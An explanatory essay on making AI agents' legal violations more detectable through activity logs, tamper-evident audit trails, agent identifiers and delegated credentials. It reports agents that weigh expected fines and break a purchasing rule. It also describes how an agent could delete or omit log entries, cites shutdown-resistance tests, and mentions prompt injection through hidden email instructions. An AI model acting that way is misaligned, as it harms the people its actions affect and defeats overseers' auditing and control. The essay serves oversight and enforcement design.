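# Raising detection certainty for AI agents through logging, audit trails and agent identification

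## Why the probability of detection matters to an agent that weighs penalties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little supervision of each step. People already use agents to write software, research markets and make purchases, and an agent can break the law while doing these tasks. It might use a patented design without a licence, overstate a forecast to investors or buy from a supplier banned by regulation. Researchers in law and computer science have proposed detecting more of these violations through compulsory logs of an agent's actions, identifiers that tie the agent to a responsible person, software that monitors for suspect behaviour, and payments that investigators can trace. How well these measures work depends partly on how the agent, or the person behind it, decides whether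 to obey the law.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its deployer is the organisation that runs it, and its developer is the organisation that built it. One company can fill all these roles, but they are often split among several parties. For example, a retailer may hire a purchasing agent from a software firm, which runs it on a model from an AI laboratory. The retailer is then the principal and the software firm is the deployer.

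### The decision rule

Economists treat the decision to break a law like any other choice under risk. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

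EU = *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *Y* the income from the offence (including any satisfaction it brings) and U the function that turns income into utility.

A risk-neutral reasoner values a gamble at its average payoff, so U(*Y*) is *Y* and the right-hand side reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If *b* is the gain from a violation and *s* is the sanction, the reasoner expects to gain from the violation when *b* > *p* × *s*. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) states the rule in this form. The product *p* × *s* is the expected sanction, and expected-sanction reasoning means deciding whether to obey a law by comparing the gain from breaking it with that product.

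Under the simple rule, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *s*, but attitudes to risk can make one deter more than the other. Shavell compares a sanction of $1,000 at a probability of 20% with one of $500 at 40%. Both have an expected value of $200, but the larger and less likely one deters a risk-averse person more. Becker cites a common observation among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. If the observation is right, his model implies that offenders like risk. An AI agent's attitude to risk presumably depends on its training and instructions, so it would be unwise to assume either result for agents in general.

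Raising the fine is cheaper than raising *p*, which takes more police, judges and juries. Becker showed that with risk-neutral offenders the least costly policy is a tiny probability combined with an enormous penalty. But Shavell points out that a fine can't deter beyond what the offender is able to pay, and Becker allowed that judges and juries may balk at convicting when the punishment is very severe. Becker also considered the opposite policy, with *p* close to 1 and the punishment just above the gain. He wrote that this would cut offences almost at will, but he objected to the expense. He noted that better technology lowers the expense, citing fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control". Logs and identifiers for AI agents are further examples of such technology.

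### Who does the calculating

Either the agent or its principal can carry out this reasoning, and the difference matters for what a detection measure has to change.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule in the standing instructions required purchases above $1,000 to come from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400. In one version, the instructions added that the fine was $2,400 and that an audit was unlikely to catch the purchase. Because the fine equalled the saving, the violation was profitable on average at any probability of detection below one. In the paper's opening illustration, the agent weighs the saving against the expected fine and recommends the cheapest uncertified supplier.

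It matters that the money in that calculation belonged to the company rather than the agent. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) lists sanctions that could fall on an agent itself, such as disabling it, striking it off a register or confiscating its assets, but doubts that the threat of them would deter it. His earlier article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), gives a reason: agents do not by default value money or freedom. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), make the more general point that a penalty deters a robot only to the extent that someone has built the penalty into the robot's weighing of risk and reward. An agent instructed to save its company money already weighs fines, because they cost the company money. An agent instructed only to finish a task may have no *s* in its calculation, in which case even certain punishment of the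 company would not deter it.

The principal's calculation is more familiar. Kolt draws on the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised anyone wanting to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. Kolt suggests that the developers and users of agents may fit this description as well as the agents do. A principal of this kind decides whether the job is worth the expected sanction and then chooses a tool for it. Such a principal would want what *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls "AI henchmen", systems optimised to serve their principals whether or not the orders are legal. The paper warns that market demand could make these systems more common.

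Handing the job to an agent can also lower the principal's *p*. An employee whom a manager tells to falsify a record may refuse, or may later talk to investigators. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, observe that an agent built merely to do what its principal intends lacks the fear of prison, the concern for reputation and the personal morality that hold human subordinates back. They were writing about agents in government, but a private firm's agent lacks them too. Logs and monitors would then partly replace a witness whom the principal has removed. (An alternative is to build agents that refuse illegal orders whatever the odds of detection, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, advocate.)

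Deterrence depends on what the agent or its principal believes the probability of detection, *p*, to be. An agent bases its estimate on its training and instructions, while a principal may rely on experience or a lawyer's advice. If the principal has read about a new monitoring system and the agent has not, the system will change only the principal's estimate.

### Five steps from an act to a sanction

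Becker's *p* is a single number, the share of offences that end in conviction. For an AI agent it helps to split the number up, because each proposed measure acts on a different part of it. Suppose an agent files a false customs declaration for an importer. The importer pays a penalty only if five things happen:

1. **Recording.** A log or some other record captures what the agent did.
2. **Flagging.** A monitor, which may be a person, a rule or another model, reads the record and marks the declaration as a suspected violation.
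3. **Attribution.** Someone links the agent to the importer.
4. **Reporting.** Someone who knows this tells the customs authority.
5. **Sanction.** The authority imposes the penalty.

Each step has a probability conditional on the step before. The flagging probability, for instance, is the chance that a monitor flags the declaration given that a record of it exists. Multiplying the five probabilities gives *p*. From here on, detection covers every step from recording to reporting, so that an enforcer knows of the act and who answers for the agent.

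In a hypothetical case, a false declaration gains an importer $10,000 and carries a $50,000 fine if detected. The expected fine exceeds the gain once the probability of detection, *p*, is above 0.2.

| | Weak detection | Better records and identifiers | The same, with more frequent sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flagging | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
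| Reporting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Detection (product of the above) | 2.5% | about 76% | about 76% |
| Sanction, once detected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected sanction | $125 | about $3,800 | about $19,000 |
| Does the violation pay? | Yes | Yes | No |

In this example, better records and identifiers make detection thirty times as likely, but the importer still profits from the violation. Even perfect detection would not change that, because only one detected violation in ten leads to a fine, which limits the expected sanction to $5,000. Fining every detected violation would not be enough either if detection stayed at 2.5%, since the expected sanction would be $1,250. With detection at 76%, the authority has to fine a little over a quarter of the cases it detects to make the violation unprofitable. If it still fined only one detected violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $4 million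 under weak detection or about $131,000 under strong detection.

Holding the last probability at 0.1 also assumes that the authority can handle more cases. Out of 1,000 such violations, weak detection brings 25 to the authority, which fines two or three. Better detection brings it about 760, and fining one in ten of those means about 76 fines. If the authority had the staff for only two or three, the expected sanction would stay at roughly $125.

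The chain is a simplification. A competitor might complain to customs before any monitor flags the declaration, and the log would then serve only as evidence. Where authorities often learn of offences without a monitor's flag, the product understates *p*. The sanction step also depends on more than the authority's willingness to act, since for many offences a prosecutor must prove a state of mind such as intention or knowledge.

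### Why underenforced law invites the calculation

An underenforced law is a valid law whose violations are seldom punished. When punishment is nearly certain and exceeds the gain, someone who weighs penalties acts the same way as someone who simply obeys, so calculating gains little. Their behavior diverges as *p* falls. At the weak-detection figures above, the statutory fine is $50,000, but a violation is profitable if it gains more than $125. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to the expected cost of breaking such a law, and someone who checks the enforcement record has an advantage over someone who reads only the statute.

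Laws that are only partly enforced are common. Kolt attributes partial enforcement to the limited administrative capacity of human institutions. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished, given what it costs to catch them. Legislators may sometimes have relied on weak enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues cite work on European data-protection law which found that comprehensive automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules effects their drafters never intended. An agent that weighs gains against expected sanctions will therefore encounter many laws it has reason to violate, including laws that most people obey without considering the odds of being caught.

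Becker said that his theory does not require "lightning-fast calculation", but an AI agent can come close to it, and can repeat a profitable violation many times. If the log in the earlier importer example is complete but detection is otherwise weak, each false declaration might have a 0.5% chance of ending in a fine. A hundred declarations would gain the importer $1 million, and if each carries its own separate risk, the expected fines come to $25,000. But a complete log also lets an investigator who has caught one declaration search back for the others. The chance that at least one of the hundred ends in a fine is about 39%, and if that one leads the authority to fine all hundred, the expected total is close to $2 million, which is more than the importer gains from repeating the violation. Stored records therefore have a deterrent value that the calculation for a single violation leaves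 out, provided the authority searches the log and acts on what it finds.

### The three visibility measures

Current proposals for raising detection draw heavily on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three kinds of measure for obtaining it. Agent identifiers indicate whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that a deployer can flag or stop problematic behaviour. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation. Monitoring and logging can each be used alone. For example, a filter can block an action immediately without storing anything, and a log can preserve a record of an action whose harm nobody recognises until months later.

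The scheme centres on deployers because they already have access to the inputs and outputs of the agents they run. Chan and colleagues sketch how it could work in a case of financial fraud. Third parties report an agent that is running scams. A regulator matches the identifier on the agent's transactions to a file on the agent and the parties behind it, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

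Among the five steps, logs make recording more likely, monitoring makes flagging more likely, and identifiers make attribution more likely. The measures help less directly with reporting, since a deployer that flags something can inform the authorities but nothing in the technology makes it do so. None of the measures affects the last step. In a plain-language summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan concedes that information does not reduce risk by itself and that someone needs effective processes for acting on it.

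Chan and colleagues had aims beyond deterrence, including understanding how much people rely on agents and how agents affect one another. They called for more research on the measures and their harms, especially to privacy, rather than immediate adoption. In a 2025 paper that Okamoto and colleagues cite, Chan and others argued that governing agents requires infrastructure around them as well as better training. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposed registering agents so that each agent's conduct can be traced to a legal person.

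## Activity logs: what they record and how alteration is made visible

How much an activity log raises the chance of detection depends on what it records and whether someone hiding a violation can change it. For example, suppose the purchasing assistant from the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues ignores the rule that purchases above $1,000 must come from certified suppliers, and pays $2,800 to an uncertified firm, Supplier B.

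### From a request to a log entry

The language model inside an agent requests a payment, and other software makes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The model receives descriptions of the tools it may use and produces a structured request. The software around the model, often called the harness, carries out the request and passes the result back. In this case the request names the payment tool, the amount ($2,800) and the recipient (Supplier B). Many companies also route such requests through a gateway, a separate program that checks each one before forwarding it to the payment provider.

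The model, the harness, the gateway and the payment provider could each write a different record of the payment. The model can summarize what it did and why, but the summary may be wrong. The harness has the full conversation, the exact request and the result. The gateway has the request as sent, but usually not the reasons for it. The provider's record shows where the money went, but may not show that an agent sent it.

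Many agents can run commands and edit files on the machine where they work. If the log is a file on that machine, the agent can delete the line about Supplier B or stop the program that writes it. An agent that weighs penalties has reason to do so, since deleting a line takes almost no effort and lowers the probability of a fine. The usual remedy is a logging service with its own credentials, which accepts new entries but gives the agent no command for changing old ones. A gateway can also write the entry before it forwards the payment and refuse to forward anything it fails to record.

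This protects the log from the agent but not from the deployer, whose administrators control both the gateway and the logging service. If the deployer or its client wanted the cheap supplier, the bank's and Supplier B's records may be the only ones they don't control. One draft format for agent records doesn't even specify whether the recording system must be independent of the agent, as Cowper (2026) notes in a blog post.

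Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for the messages that pass between them. The protocol partly supports tracing. Its specification has long defined log messages that a tool's server can send to the agent's software, and a metadata field that can carry an identifier from one call to the next. But the log messages are optional, whoever runs the tool decides what goes into them, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to store them or protect them from changes, so a deployer that wants an audit trail has to build it separately.

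### What the entry has to contain

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool request by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments (details such as the recipient and amount of a payment), the scope of the delegated authority, the context and the source of the information that led to the request. A log entry also needs the result, because a request may fail, and a way to tell which copy of the agent made the request.

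The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its July draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), would require deployments to keep durable, tamper-evident audit records, meaning that later changes can be detected, and to record at least seven listed items. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a version called AIMS, which mainly concerns how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. The table compares the July list with what an investigator would want to know about the payment.

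| Field | Entry for this payment | On the IETF's minimum list? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent copy | Purchasing agent, version 4.2, copy 118 | Yes, as an authenticated agent identifier |
| Principal | The retailer's buying department | Yes, where there is one |
| Authority | Permission no. 5531, approved by a named buyer | Only the decision to allow or refuse |
| Tool | Payment service | Yes |
| Arguments | $2,800 to Supplier B | No |
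| Result | Payment completed | No |
| Time | 2 June 2026, 10:02, transaction 77 | Yes, with an identifier that links related records |

The list also covers any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the minimum fields in AIMS still leave out the arguments. Without the arguments, an auditor can't check the purchasing rule. An entry might correctly record that copy 118 asked the payment service to make a payment at 10:02 and that the gateway allowed it, but it wouldn't show whether the purchase exceeded $1,000 and therefore whether the rule applied. It also wouldn't include the supplier's name, which the auditor needs to look up the supplier's certification. Zhao calls a claim undecidable when the records are consistent with both compliance and violation, and argues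 that an auditor should then name the missing record instead of guessing.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The July draft also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, and a regulator could reasonably argue that reconstructing a payment requires knowing its recipient. Deployers can also log more than the minimum. If the deployer's log and the payment provider's record contain the same transaction identifier, an investigator can match them and get the recipient from the provider's record. But a deployer that prefers to log little could still record only the listed items and leave the purchasing rule uncheckable.

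Some proposals would close the gap. Zhao reports that the software security community OWASP, in a 2026 list of security risks, asks deployers to log the arguments. A draft submitted to the IETF proposes a signed record that commits to the exact request put up for approval, and a second record for the request actually sent. An investigator could use the two records to show that someone approved a payment to Supplier A and the agent then sent one to Supplier B. Someone would still have to keep the requests themselves, because an investigator can use a cryptographic commitment to confirm a recipient's name but not to recover it.

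### Making later changes visible

Suppose the log contains every field, and someone later wants it to show a payment to Supplier A, which is certified. A hash chain makes that edit noticeable. A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to find two pieces of data with the same string under a modern function. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

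*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*. The three entries below use invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, agent requests prices from suppliers | none | a1f4 |
| 2 | 10:02, agent pays $2,800 to Supplier B | a1f4 | 7c09 |
| 3 | 10:03, agent reports the purchase as complete | 7c09 | e352 |

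If someone changes Supplier B to Supplier A, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 19bd. Entry 3 still contains 7c09, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is a1f4.

A more careful forger would also recalculate entry 3. The whole chain would then be consistent, but its final hash would be different, perhaps 5a80 instead of e352. The chain would also be consistent if the forger cut off the last two entries. Computing hashes requires no secret, so a chain by itself offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file.

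The logging service can digitally sign each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who alters an entry can't produce a valid signature for the new version unless they have the private key, so the key shouldn't be on a machine that the agent can use. If the deployer is a suspect, the deployer shouldn't hold the key either.

Outside anchoring can expose changes made even by a forger who has the key. At regular intervals, the logging service sends the latest hash to another party, such as an auditor. If the auditor received e352 at 11:00, a chain whose third entry has the hash 5a80 can't be the chain that existed then. The auditor stores only the hash, which reveals nothing about the purchases. Before 11:00, however, someone with the key could have rewritten everything since the previous anchor, so the interval between anchors determines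 how long a forger has to alter entries undetected. Guarding against an agent that can alter the log within seconds of an action would require an interval much shorter than an hour.

Checking one entry in a long chain against an anchored hash means recomputing every later link. A Merkle tree makes this quicker. The service hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. The auditor stores the root. To prove that the payment to Supplier B is in the tree, the service supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the stored root. Each level halves the number of hashes, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A regulator can therefore verify one suspicious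 payment without obtaining the other 999,999 entries, many of which may contain confidential business information.

### What an unaltered log leaves open

If the key is secure and anchors are frequent, these techniques can show that the entries now in the log are the ones the service originally wrote. They can't show that the entries were true. If the agent attached the false note "supplier certified: yes" to its payment request, the log will preserve that note unchanged. The techniques also can't show that the log includes every relevant action, because a payment that nobody recorded has no hash to check.

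Zhao works through an example with invented records. A firm's agent can email documents, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. To make the statement checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a person approved beforehand. The agent writes one log, the server that issues permissions writes another, and the mail gateway records every delivery.

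For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment, and the permission server logged an approval four seconds before delivery, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. Under the July IETF draft, too, a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough for authorisation. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the record can't show whether they did.

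A third email has no recorded permission, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The approval may have been in the lost file, so Zhao treats the email as undecidable. The totals also differ. The agent's log passes every signature and hash check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that was not logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

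Zhao also gives a short proof that signing cannot repair such an omission. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the second, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so anyone who judges by the log alone must reach the same conclusion about both. "Compliant" would be wrong in the second version and "non-compliant" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because they cover the same entries in both versions. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate.

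Zhao reports a 2026 preprint in which Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how an outside log would perform against an agent trying to avoid it. The hash chain's failure is easier to generalise, because a hash chain isn't designed to catch an entry that was false or missing from the start.

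A log needs to be more complete to prove innocence than to prove guilt. An investigator can contradict a claim of compliance with one well-documented violation, although showing that an agent acted without permission also takes a complete record of permissions. Supporting the claim requires ruling out every violation that the log might have missed. An incomplete log can therefore still deter violations if its gaps are random. For example, a log that misses half of an importer's false customs declarations still exposes the other half.

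Deliberate gaps are much worse. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them illegal, and leaves exactly those ten out of the log. The log is 99.9% complete, but the probability that it records a violation is zero. The recording figure of 0.99 in the earlier customs example must therefore be the share of violations logged, which a deployer can't establish by reporting the share of all actions logged.

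Zhao's remedy is a second record kept by someone other than the agent and its operators. The deployer, or preferably an auditor, checks each record against the other. A payment in the bank's records but not in the agent's log suggests an omission, and one in the log but not in the bank's records suggests a failed payment or a false entry. The comparison works only for actions that must pass through whoever keeps the second record. Banks record payments, but an agent that uses a patented design in an internal product may leave no record outside the company.

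### Who has to keep logs

The clearest legal duties are in the European Union's AI Act, and they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

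Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evidence, although the IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), a draft on verifiable records for AI, lists tamper-evident storage as a legal logging requirement. The article also doesn't specify who should write the log. In *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a contributor to a Commission discussion site objects that most agent logging produces the operator's own account, which an outsider has no independent reason to believe. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to be checking.

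Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act defines a provider, broadly, as the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty for the logs under their control, with the same six-month minimum.

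None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One stated reason was the delay in technical standards. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. An agent that screens job applicants probably qualifies, while the purchasing agent probably doesn't, so the Act may never require a log of the payment to Supplier B.

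The other documents that deployers are likely to meet don't create legal duties by themselves:

- **IETF drafts.** AIMS is unfinished, and its "must" is addressed to people who choose to implement it.
- **NIST drafts.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards agency, published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. According to Zhao, one covers documentation for models and datasets and leaves whole systems for later, and the other covers evaluation. Neither would tell a company which agent actions to log.
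- **Guidance from cyber agencies.** *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six national cybersecurity agencies issued in May 2026, is advice.
- **Logging standards.** An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

A contract can make any of these binding on the companies that sign it. Older record-keeping laws still apply when an agent does the work, and the *VAP Framework* cites the American rules on securities brokers' records as an example.

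Six months is short compared with the time an investigation can take. The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, five years from an infringement of the Act to use its powers. If six months was a suitable retention period for the system, a deployer could lawfully have deleted the relevant log four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office may order a company to retain data, but the order can't recover data already deleted.

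A deployer that weighs penalties may prefer a missing log to a damaging one. In the customs example from the previous section, a complete record of a hundred false declarations could cost the importer $5 million in fines. If the penalty for losing the record were $100,000, losing it would be cheaper. Zhao asks whether a missing entry should ever count as a violation. A rule that presumed a violation wherever an entry was missing would remove the importer's incentive to lose the record, but it would also punish a firm that lost an hour of records while moving its storage. A compromise would be to base the penalty for a missing log on the value of the transactions it should have covered, and to reduce the penalty for deployers whose records an independent party can largely reconstruct.

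## Agent identifiers: linking an action to a responsible person

How much an agent identifier helps with attribution depends on what it names and whether anyone has checked its link to a responsible person. Suppose the purchasing agent's log is complete and unaltered, and one entry records that copy 118 paid $2,800 to Supplier B. An investigator still has to find out who is responsible for copy 118. If "copy 118" is only a name that a program gave itself, any other program could have used it, and the investigator might accuse the wrong company.

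### What an identifier can name

At least five things behind the payment could have an identifier, and each answers a different question.

| What the identifier names | In this example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI laboratory's language model | Are other agents built on this model likely to do the same thing? |
| Product | Purchasing agent, version 4.2 | Which software needs correcting? |
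| Running copy | Copy 118 | Which log should the investigator read, and which copy should someone stop? |
| Deployer | The software firm | Who holds the records and can shut the agent down? |
| Principal | The retailer, and the buyer who approved the purchase | Who wanted the purchase and may owe the fine? |

One identifier rarely reveals the others. Many companies may build on the same model, so an investigator who knows only the model knows almost nothing about who ordered the payment. Supplier B may want to know that the retailer will pay but not care which model the agent uses. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request gives little guidance on whether to allow it. A website can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

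Fines usually fall on the deployer or the principal, so their identifiers matter most for deterrence. An action can often be traced to them through the identifier of the running copy. For example, a software firm may run the same product for hundreds of retailers, and the copy's identifier may be the only thing that distinguishes one retailer's purchases from another's.

### Agents that copy, split and merge

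*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of linking an agent's action to a responsible person with an invented case set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and uses a service running on another company's model, while small open-source agents examine nearby routers. Three months later federal investigators arrive, because the home network has been connecting through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. A program identifying itself as build 3847.20b of the original agent authorised one of the connections. Nobody claims that build, and the agents that examined the routers no longer exist.

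It isn't clear how many agents took part. The original agent and its seventeen copies started out identical, so they could count as one agent or eighteen. Agents from different companies worked together so closely that they might count as one. A deployer may replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece over several years, while other agents exist for only a few seconds. If someone copies an agent midway through a task, there is no obvious rule for deciding which copy is the original. Researchers can't settle these questions by looking inside the models, because they can't yet interpret most of what they find there. Behaviour can also mislead, since two copies may act alike while pursuing different goals.

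The problem also arises for the underlying models. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the literature assumes it is clear what counts as one model but lacks a framework for counting models.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an agent's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates agents from one another by their goals. Thick identity is meant to ensure that a penalty falls on the agent whose behaviour it is supposed to change, because confiscating one agent's assets would not deter another agent with different goals.

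An investigator who wants to fine the principal needs only thin identity. If all eighteen copies ran under the householder's account, the investigator could fine the householder without deciding how many agents there were. But they would still have to tell the householder's agents from strangers' agents, which is the difficulty in the case of the unclaimed build.

Thick identity matters if the agent itself weighs sanctions. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will have to influence agents directly, because principals can't foresee or supervise every decision they delegate. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often when told that the machine held the only copy of them. They take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. The models may just have reacted to a more alarming instruction, so the result is weak evidence about where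 one agent ends and another begins.

### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Each A-corp would have a unique number and a secret digital key. Anything an agent did with that key, or with a more limited credential derived from it, would legally be the act of the A-corp. The A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a sub-agent that exceeded its instructions.

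This provides thin identity directly, since the credential can be traced to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from incentives. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, and the A-corp would hold both. An agent that controls the key would therefore have reason to share it only with agents that have the same goals, because others could waste the assets or incur fines. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those whose agents share goals. The argument is theoretical and depends on computing power being hard for agents to obtain outside an A-corp.

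Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake. That could weaken deterrence even with perfect attribution. Suppose the importer from the earlier example files its false customs declaration through an A-corp with assets of $5,000. The importer keeps the $10,000 gain, and customs can collect only $5,000 of the $50,000 fine from the A-corp. The violation is then profitable even if detection and punishment are certain. They answer that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that humans who order a wrongful act remain liable for it. The expected sanction would then depend on how readily courts imposed such liability.

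They doubt that companies would adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer's business partner may not want to check them. They propose eventually requiring agents to register before taking significant public actions and requiring businesses to check the registration. Businesses that fail to check could perhaps be made jointly liable for the harm.

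In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the same three authors, objects that the bill has no register of keys and no disclosure of owners. The bill would make such a company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim would first have to find out which company's agents were responsible.

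Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, are less sure that a new legal person is necessary. They note that existing liability, property and company law can hold people accountable for their agents, and that principals might use a new entity to avoid liability.

### A delegated credential, step by step

An A-corp would rely on delegated credentials, but any company can use them. Suppose a buyer at the retailer wants the purchasing agent to order packaging.

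1. **Someone verifies a person.** The retailer's login system checks the buyer's identity, for example with a password and a hardware key. An outside body, such as a bank or a company register, has already confirmed that the retailer exists.
2. **The buyer grants limited authority.** The buyer allows the agent to spend up to $6,000 on packaging before 30 June. An authorisation server, the program that issues permissions, puts this into a token. The token is a short, digitally signed statement of whose authority the agent has, what it may do and when the permission expires.
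3. **The agent presents the token.** Copy 118 attaches the token to its order and signs the order with its own private key.
4. **A sub-agent receives less authority.** Copy 118 starts a second agent to order samples. It issues that agent a token for purchases of up to $100, valid for one hour.
5. **The receiving site checks the chain.** When the sub-agent places an order, the supplier's system verifies the signature on each token, the expiry dates and the sub-agent's own key. It also checks that the order falls within every limit in the chain.

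The sub-agent's authority is the overlap of all the permissions above it. If *A*₁ is the set of actions that the buyer allowed and *A*₂ the set that copy 118 passed on, the sub-agent may do only what is in both:

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂

Its spending limit is therefore the smaller of $6,000 and $100. If someone changed the $100 to $5,000, the token's signature would no longer match. If copy 118 issued a validly signed token for $8,000, the supplier should still refuse any order above $6,000. Someone also has to keep a running total of spending, because if copy 118 gave $100 tokens to a hundred sub-agents, they could together spend $10,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

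The signature in step 3 protects against token theft. Some tokens work for anyone who holds them, but if the site also requires a signature from the agent's key, a thief who copies the token can't use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the July IETF draft whose minimum log fields appear above, adds that credentials should expire quickly and that the language model must never have access to them. The surrounding software holds the keys, so a hostile web page can't trick the model into revealing them.

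When a chain like this is intact, an investigator can trace the payment from the token to copy 118, then to the buyer's permission and the retailer. The chain doesn't make the payment lawful. If the buyer's permission didn't require certified suppliers, a $2,800 payment to Supplier B would pass every check.

The chain may also lead to someone who never wanted the payment. Surapani and colleagues describe how text from an untrusted source, such as instructions hidden in an email, can cause an agent to use its principal's authority for someone else's purposes. If an attacker wrote a payment instruction into a supplier's message, the buyer would appear to have authorised the payment. An investigator would need the agent's inputs as well as its credentials to tell whether the instruction came from the buyer or the attacker.

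### Where the link to a person breaks

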